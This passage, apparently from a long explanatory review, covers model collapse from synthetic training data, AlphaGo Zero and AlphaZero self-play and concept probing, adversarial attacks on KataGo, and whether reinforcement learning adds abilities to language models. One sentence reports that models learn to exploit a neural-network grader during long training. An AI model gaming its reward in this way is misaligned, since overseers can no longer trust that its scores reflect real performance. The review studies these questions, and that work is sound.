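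Most of the disagreement comes from three different assumptions. Error grows without limit if developers discard the old data and keep the number of samples fixed, but it levels off if they keep the original data. If the synthetic source has a fixed flaw that no later round corrects, even a small share of its output eventually limits how much a larger data set can help. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves a version of the first two results for bell curves and regression, where collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data remains in use.

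### Selecting what goes into training

In all of these experiments, developers train on whatever the model produces, without checking it. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues added a checker like those in the previous section. They trained some models to compute eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) and others to summarise news articles. Training on unselected generated data made both kinds of model worse, but selecting the data with a checker, even an imperfect one, could prevent this.

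But removing some of the data at random does not have this effect. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) repeatedly trained two language models with 7 billion parameters over ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages. The researchers then made the next model by fine-tuning the original base model on all the passages, a random 70%, or the best 70% as judged by a larger model. The larger model judged each passage by whether it could answer questions from the passage and summarise it, and whether the passage contradicted itself.

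A score measured how closely similarity of meaning went with similarity of sentence structure. In English, for example, sentences about one person giving something to another tend to share a structure, regardless of the people or the gift. Linguists call this property compositionality. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then dropped to 0.31 by the tenth. A smaller early rise also appeared when the first generation learned from perfectly regular artificial sentences, so the removal of noise from human text may not fully explain it. Only the filter based on quality kept the score up.

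Guo and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people learn an invented language from one another in a chain. The language becomes simpler with each learner, and it stays expressive only if the learners also have to use it to communicate. The quality filter corresponds to the listener in that communication. It also adds outside information, because the judge had 13 billion parameters and the models it judged had 7 billion. The experiment therefore shows that a good filter helps, but not that a model could filter its own output.

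No filter can bring back a rare category that has disappeared from a model's output. A filter may speed up the loss if it misclassifies unusual material as bad. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible. That is true of a loop with no outside data, but a developer who still has the original data, or an earlier model, can go back to it.

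### How much real data is enough

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analyze the bell curve case when all data accumulates and each new batch mixes real and generated samples that nobody can tell apart. Let *r* be the share of real samples in a batch and *w* the batch's share of all the data so far. They show that the fitted curve approaches the true one if and only if the sum of *r* × *w* over all rounds is infinite.

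If the batches are all the same size, *w* shrinks roughly as 1/*t*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so any fixed share of real data is enough, even one in a million. The share can even shrink toward zero if it does so slowly enough. A share that falls as 1/log *t* is enough, but one that falls as 1/√*t* is not.

"Enough" here means enough over an infinite number of rounds. If at least half of each batch is real, the squared error in the mean falls about as fast as with real data alone. Below one half, it falls in proportion to 1/*t*²ʳ, where *t* is the number of rounds and *r* is the share of real data. With 5% real data, that is 1/*t*⁰·¹, so halving the squared error takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting and removing generated data is still worthwhile. Their tests on an image generator fitted the theory.

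This guarantee is compatible with the finding in *Strong Model Collapse* that one synthetic example in a thousand can do lasting harm. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes a synthetic source with a permanent flaw, whereas the generator here learns from the same growing pool of data as the model, so each new real sample also corrects the generator.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more demanding condition. It considers a model that chooses from a list of possible outcomes, samples at a temperature *T* and never learns its training data perfectly. Its proof of stability requires the ratio of human to synthetic data to exceed 1/(*T*δ), where δ is the probability of the rarest outcome in the human data. At temperature 1, if the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a million, the proof requires more than a million human examples for every synthetic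 one.

No developer comes close to such a ratio. However, the theorem shows only that this much human data is sufficient, and much less might be enough. The condition is strict partly because Marchi and colleagues measure distance in a way that gives weight to rare outcomes, which barely affect ordinary distance when the list of possible outcomes is long. A bell curve has no rare outcomes that can be lost separately, because its mean and variance determine the whole curve. A modest number of real samples is enough to determine both.

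Counting how often a category appears may not reveal a loss either. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories, adding random disturbances to some of the generated data between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The disturbances had pushed images of other items into the "bag" category and scattered the real bags away from its centre.

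### When models learn from one another

A model's synthetic data often comes from other developers' models. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network of models that train on one another's output. They call a source stable if it stays the same between rounds of training, as a supply of human data or a finished model that nobody retrains would. A group of models that learn only from themselves and one another, without a stable source, will collapse, and so will every model that learns from that group, directly or through other models.

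A model can therefore train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, as long as that data traces back only to stable sources. It can also collapse despite receiving plenty of human data if it learns from even one unstable group. In one of the examples, adding one arrow to the network makes a teacher model that had finished training start learning from its student. The teacher becomes unstable, and every model in the network collapses, even though one of them still receives human data directly.

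The theorem assumes an endless series of rounds in which every source keeps supplying at least a fixed share of the training data, and models do not otherwise keep their old data. Developers can break any of these conditions by dropping a source, checking its output or keeping a data set from before 2022, when little of the web was machine-written. The result is most useful as a warning that a developer's risk depends on how its suppliers trained their models as well as on its own proportion of human data.

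### Synthetic data in practice

Developers already pretrain on a lot of synthetic text, most of it from a separate model and much of it based on human documents. According to Microsoft's December 2024 technical report on Phi-4, synthetic text made up 40% of the pretraining tokens, and web pages rewritten by a model made up another 15%. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a public data set from the same month, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which models generated 1.9 trillion from web pages. Both are closer to distillation from an already trained model than to a model training on its own output.

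The largest controlled comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* by Kang and colleagues (2025), who trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of data. Training only on web text rephrased by a model was no better than training on ordinary web text. But when there was plenty of data, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Training only on textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch led to notably higher loss on many kinds of text, and mixtures containing these passages showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. Rephrasing keeps the content of a human page, including its rare facts, whereas the content of text written from scratch comes from the model. The study covered only one round of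 training on synthetic data, so it cannot show what would happen over several generations.

For fine-tuning, the useful amount of synthetic data depends on how much original data there is. Kazdan and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on mixtures of examples from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data set and answers written by a fine-tuned copy of the same model. With 1,024 original examples or fewer, adding a small number of synthetic ones reduced the loss, and the best number to add was about 1,024. With more original examples than that, adding synthetic ones nearly always increased the loss, and a set of only original examples could beat a mixture containing ten times as many original examples. The researchers did not select the synthetic answers for quality, though most developers would.

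No one has shown that a deployed model collapsed because of repeated training on generated data. The most discussed possible case is from around April 2026, when ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI measured an increase of more than 3,800% in some settings, and some commentators called it model collapse. The sudden overuse of one word resembles the amplification of a quirk, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues list among the phenomena called model collapse. But a quirk can also arise in other ways, for example from a reward that happens to favour it. Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers without repeated training on web text, as a later section describes.

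Turgeman and Tirer note that models have kept improving even as their web data contains more and more machine-written text. This rules out a general decline of the kind seen when generated data replaces all other data. It is weaker evidence about rare knowledge, because a model can improve on average while getting worse at uncommon dialects or obscure facts. Developers also can't easily tell how much of their training data is machine-written. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a detector for synthetic text in training data, observes that earlier experiments describe how collapse proceeds but don't provide a way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated.

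## What did game-playing systems learn without human examples?

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used no human games in training and became much stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how they trained it.

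### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. AlphaGo Zero combined search with imitation, as in expert iteration, and also learned from the result of each game:

1. A neural network, with random weights at the start, takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability *p* for each move. The other is a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
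2. A search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Whenever a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average forecast for each move that led there.
3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited it. Some random noise in the search ensures that unusual moves get a try.
4. The same network plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
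5. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to the search's share of visits to each move, π, and *v* moves closer to *z*.
6. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next 25,000 games.

In step 2, each simulation follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average forecast for that move so far, and *U* is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

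*U* = *c* × *p* × √*N*/(1 + *n*).

Here *n* is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the total for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose 99 of 100 visits went to a move with a probability of 0.5, and one went to a move with a probability of 0.05. The bonus is 0.05*c* for the first move and 0.25*c* for the second, so the search will soon visit the second again unless its forecasts are much worse.

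In step 5, training minimises

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty for large weights. At the start, the forecasts are noise, and the only reliable information is the score of finished games. The network can use it to learn which positions near the end of a game are won. The search can then steer towards those positions from earlier in the game, and so on back towards the opening.

In three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament between the programs. A program rated 200 points higher than its opponent is expected to win about 75% of games.

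| Program | Training on human games | Elo rating | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 | None |

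Without search to look ahead during the game, AlphaGo Zero's final network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan. Search added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating.

### How much difference human games made

To compare self-play with learning from people, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in a collection of human games. This human-trained network chose the same move as a professional in 54.3% of positions. After three days of training, the self-taught network did so in 49.0% of positions. But it played much better, and beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours. Silver and colleagues infer that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

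The difference in moves was modest, however. A typical position offers a couple of hundred legal moves, and the self-taught network's first choice still matched the professional's about half the time. The larger network, which was far stronger, matched professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%. On this measure, the program's moves did not become less human as it got further beyond human ability. The measure covers only positions from human games, though, and AlphaGo Zero's own games may have led to less familiar ones. The paper is also inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. According to its text, the human-trained one did, but in its table the self-taught one has the lower error.

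The 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master does not by itself show that human examples had held the earlier program back. Master used the same learning algorithm but began with human games. It also used features that engineers had designed by hand, and either difference could have contributed to its loss.

AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, came from a version that had first learned from people. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move. Move 37 therefore shows that a system can start from human examples and still depart from human practice.

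### What made self-play work

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But people still supplied the rules, a scoring method, a network design suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. Self-play also depended on several features of Go that are less common elsewhere.

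The search could look ahead because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. Rules also determine the result of running code or checking a proof, but fields such as medicine have no complete set of rules. A program can learn its own model of what follows each move, as DeepMind's MuZero did in 2019, but only from experience of the real game.

Every game also ended in an unambiguous result. The scoring rules that people use in Go do not give a definite result if a game stops before the players have settled every boundary, so DeepMind trained the program with a scoring method that works on any final board. A test suite can score code in much the same way, although it may miss errors. A business decision is harder to score because its result may take years to appear and may have many other causes.

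Finally, the opponent in self-play improved along with the player, so the two were always about equally strong. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, but a result that was 99% certain in advance carries only about 0.08 bits on average, so a beginner who plays only champions learns little from losing. A mathematical theorem does not get harder as a prover gets better, so something else has to keep supplying problems of suitable difficulty. The section on models that set their own problems covers attempts to do this with language models.

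Silver and colleagues think their method applies most directly to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. Players may not need to see everything, since *AlphaZe∗∗* reports that similar programs are "surprisingly strong" when some information is hidden. The restriction to competitive games matters more, because agents that have practised only with copies of themselves can do badly with human partners, as the section on conduct describes.

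### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in late 2017, used the same approach to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Since it never saw a human game, it might have represented chess in a way no player would recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* by looking for human concepts inside its network.

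They first expressed each concept as a function that gives a number for any position. For example, "has both bishops" is 1 if the player has both and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such functions and took others from the formula that the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions. They then trained a linear probe for each concept, which predicts its value from the network's internal activity as

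*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*,

where *z* is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for a position, and *w* and *b* are fitted weights. Each probe learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games, and the researchers tested it on others. They repeated this for every layer and for many points during training. A linear formula can do little chess analysis of its own, so if it predicts a concept well, the network has probably done most of the work. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network generally did much worse.

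Many concepts were present, including whether the player was in check, whether the opponent threatened checkmate and whether a pawn was pinned to the king. Most became easy to read only after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then quickly became easier.

McGrath and colleagues also examined which concepts best explained the network's prediction of a game's result. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became detectable after 8,000 steps and important from about 32,000. The relative values of the pieces settled close to those in beginners' books after 128,000 steps. Standard opening moves appeared between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

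Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, came to similar conclusions by studying games between versions of the program before he saw these results. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, that the one from 32,000 had a solid grasp, and that the one from 64,000 had improved mainly in its understanding of king safety.

Much of the network's computation remained unexplained. The accuracy with which concepts could be read from the network usually stopped rising about halfway through its 20 layers, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something outside the list of concepts. McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to break the network's activity into recurring patterns, but could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the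 network as AlphaZero got stronger.

A successful probe also does not prove that the network uses the concept. Probes could detect "imbalance", a concept about combinations of pieces, in early layers but not in the last shared layer, and the concept had almost no effect on the forecast. People chose every concept in advance, so the probes could find familiar ideas in AlphaZero but not unfamiliar ones.

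### Do different learners find the same concepts?

AlphaZero may have learned human concepts because they help any player win at chess. Similarly, Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, because the same world produced all their data. If they are right, we have some reason to expect recognisable concepts even in systems that learned without human examples.

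Huh and colleagues compared which pictures image models treated as similar with which captions language models treated as similar. Better language models matched the image models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that shows strong or weak agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić later found, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), that some common measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for a shared overall structure disappeared, although models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours.

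This is weak evidence about self-taught systems. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may converge partly because they learned from human choices. Huh and colleagues also accept that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge, and AlphaZero is such a system.

Repeated training runs of AlphaZero are a more direct test, and the results are mixed. The estimated piece values were much the same in three runs that started from different random weights, but the choice of openings varied between runs. In a common position in the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply, the Berlin Defence, a probability of about 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and put at least 85% on the alternative.

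The runs therefore differed only where the game allows several good answers. Someone who knew the rules of chess and every detail of the training method could have predicted that AlphaZero would value a rook above a bishop, but not which defence it would play.

AlphaZero also arrived at its opening choices differently from humans. It began with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down until its choice was about as varied as a choice among seven. In the earliest recorded human games, almost everyone moved the king's pawn first, and by the end of the twentieth century the variety had grown to the equivalent of about four moves. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether this reflects a real difference between people and networks, because human records come mostly from experts, whereas AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

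Human Go play was becoming more like that of programs such as AlphaGo Zero before those programs existed. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that compared the moves in 300 years of human games with those chosen by a similar program, and found that they matched more and more often. The match rate rose steeply after 2017, probably because people copied programs, but copying cannot explain the earlier increase.

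### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues ended their study by asking whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero. Several of them also worked on the follow-up, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), which looked for concepts without naming them in advance.

The researchers chose positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it rejected. They looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal activity that separated the two, so that

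*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and *z*⁻ the activity along a rejected one. Many directions can satisfy this, so they took the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which tends to involve few parts of the network. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the directions were useless for teaching because they described familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the directions.

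They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they weren't novel, which left about 175 of every 10,000 original candidates. A concept counted as novel if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from grandmasters' games. Such a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play, but a human player may still have thought of it before.

Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

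| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters' results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions could have tested this, but the researchers used such a control only for the student networks.

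One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where a black pawn could attack it, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward and weakened the defences of Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen later. Chess players already knew about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens, but AlphaZero combined them in a surprising way. The grandmaster called a plan in another puzzle on the same concept "not natural".

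The earlier version of the paper suggests that people rely on general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, which limit the ideas they consider. AlphaZero also trained against an opponent as strong as itself and had no reason to win quickly, whereas people often prefer simple positions where they are less likely to make a mistake.

These results support the view that AlphaZero went beyond human knowledge by finding concepts that people could then learn. They cannot show whether it also has concepts that people could never grasp, because the method kept only those that another network could learn.

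### What human Go players have learned

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs since 2017, which offers evidence on a much larger scale. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It scored each move as

100 − (win chance after the program's best move − win chance after the player's move),

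with both chances in per cent as a Go program estimated them. If the best move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the score is 97. Scientific American reports that average scores stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from known games earlier.

The rise was small. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of this research, reports that average decision quality in a separate study improved by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off. That study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), covered 749,190 moves and found the greatest improvement early in the game. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not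 improve significantly, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

Shin and colleagues' results do not show that players understand Go better. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player points out that Shin and colleagues analysed only the first 60 moves of games that last about 240. Their own earlier work had found no improvement after move 60. The blogger argues that players have memorised the corner sequences the programs play most often, and that the deciding moves usually come later.

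Shin and colleagues had rejected memorisation as an explanation because players also did better after a game had reached a position that was not in the records. The blogger replies that this test suits chess better than Go, because Go players memorise sequences for one corner at a time, and a new combination of familiar corners counts as a new position. In one of the blogger's own games, the whole-board position was new from move 7, but both players were still following memorised sequences at move 36.

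The objection seems right about what the test can detect, and it fits the finding that gains were concentrated in the opening. People can copy a program's discoveries, as they apparently did here, without being able to work out what the program would do in an unfamiliar position. The grandmaster study is better evidence of understanding because its final puzzles were new to the players, but it involved only four people.

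### The flaw that self-play missed

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's rating is 5,185, and concludes that people "will just lose every match". But a rating predicts results only against opponents who play in roughly the usual way.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source program that learned mainly through self-play. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded it. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined ten million positions per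 move, about 6,000 times the number of simulations AlphaGo Zero used per move in training.

One of the authors, a strong amateur, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so separately trained programs had the same weakness. They may have converged on it because of their similar designs and training methods rather than because of Go itself.

Self-play could miss such a weakness because it tests a program only against itself. A perfect player would have at least an even chance of beating any opponent when they take turns going first, but training checks only that each new network beats a recent one. A player could beat its predecessor in every round and still end up where it began, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Silver and colleagues saw no such cycling in AlphaGo Zero, but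 steady progress against its own earlier versions does not rule out a weakness that all the versions share.

KataGo had little chance to correct its mistake about rings during training. If one copy built a vulnerable ring, the opposing copy had the same weights and also evaluated the ring as safe, so nothing led it to begin the long sequence of moves needed to capture it. The game ended without a penalty for the mistake. Random exploration was unlikely to produce the whole sequence. The problem resembles the earlier example of a checker that always accepts one fallacy, an error that further rounds of training cannot remove. Deeper search only partly helps because it uses the same network to evaluate positions.

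KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training new attackers. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developers added positions from that attack too, and another attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions per move. Both rates are well below the original 97%, so the extra training had made KataGo harder to beat. But each new attack was another way of capturing a ring, in positions that a human player could easily handle.

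## Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and used search to find better moves than its neural network would have picked alone. Reinforcement learning for language models usually starts from a base model trained on human text and involves no search. It can raise test scores substantially, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

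### Rewards from a checker

Training with verifiable rewards repeats a short loop:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known numerical result or a programming task with a set of tests.
2. It writes several answers, each with its own chain of thought.
3. The program checks the answers. A right answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever the reasoning behind it.
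4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

To decide which answers are better, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer *i* earns the reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *m*)/*s*,

where *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

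Training then adjusts the weights to increase the average of

(new probability of answer *i* / old probability of answer *i*) × *Aᵢ*.

GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model. It gives no further credit once the ratio of new to old probabilities passes a set limit, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, all 16 answers are wrong 98% of the time. GRPO therefore teaches a model least about the problems it is least able to solve.

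### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of this method is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it from a base model with 671 billion parameters. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model tried.

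DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for using the markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine. It also avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a grader during long training.

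In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek tracked its progress on the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its accuracy to 86.7%.

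The model's chains of thought also grew to thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Nobody had written examples of this behaviour for the reinforcement learning stage. The model also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which a later section discusses.

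However, the base model's training data probably already contained examples of such behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining data included much mathematical reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It suggests that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the good ones. If so, the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could have come mostly from strengthening solutions that the base model already produced occasionally.

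### Telling "new" from "more reliable"

Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, rises whether training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, so comparing it before and after training can't distinguish the two. Researchers therefore let both models try each problem many times. If the base model solves a problem in one of 256 attempts, it could already solve it, though unreliably. If only the trained model ever solves it, training may have added that ability.

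Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 0.1%. Its chance of solving the harder one at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training then raises the model's success rate to 80% on the easier problem and lowers it to zero on the harder one.

| | Easier problem | Harder problem | pass@1 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
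| Before training | 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 82% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) is four times as high, but the model can solve fewer problems overall, which pass@1 alone doesn't show.

In practice, researchers draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes a correct one:

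pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

### Evidence that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for models trained on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Most had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

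The researchers also ran their own training on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23. The pattern was the same on programming tasks, except for one problem that only the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it already had, which matches the sharpening theory from the earlier section. But a model distilled from a stronger teacher beat its base model at every value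 of *k*.

Part of the decline in the table may come from the small training set. With 128 questions per step, the model went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. After step 150, pass@1 kept rising quickly on the training problems but hardly moved on the others. Most of the fall in pass@256 came in the same period, as one would expect if the model was overfitting to the training problems. This can't be the whole explanation, because models that other teams had trained on different data also fell behind their base models at large *k*.

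Lucky guesses are another concern, because the checker tests only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely got right. Leaving out one unclear case, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems. But even careful readers can accept flawed solutions. One solution that the paper prints as correct uses the right formula but has 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel out. The programming results are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

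The paper's claim that the base model already contains every reasoning path of the trained model goes further than the evidence. The claim rests partly on perplexity, the measure of uncertainty per token from the section on collapse. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own more typical answers. But perplexity is an average over all tokens. If a 1,000-token answer depends on ten choices, each of which the base model makes one time in ten, the base model will almost never make all ten. Yet the answer's perplexity is only about 2% higher than if those ten tokens were certain.

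### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for such decisions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then built a hybrid of the base model and the trained one. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the hybrid used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

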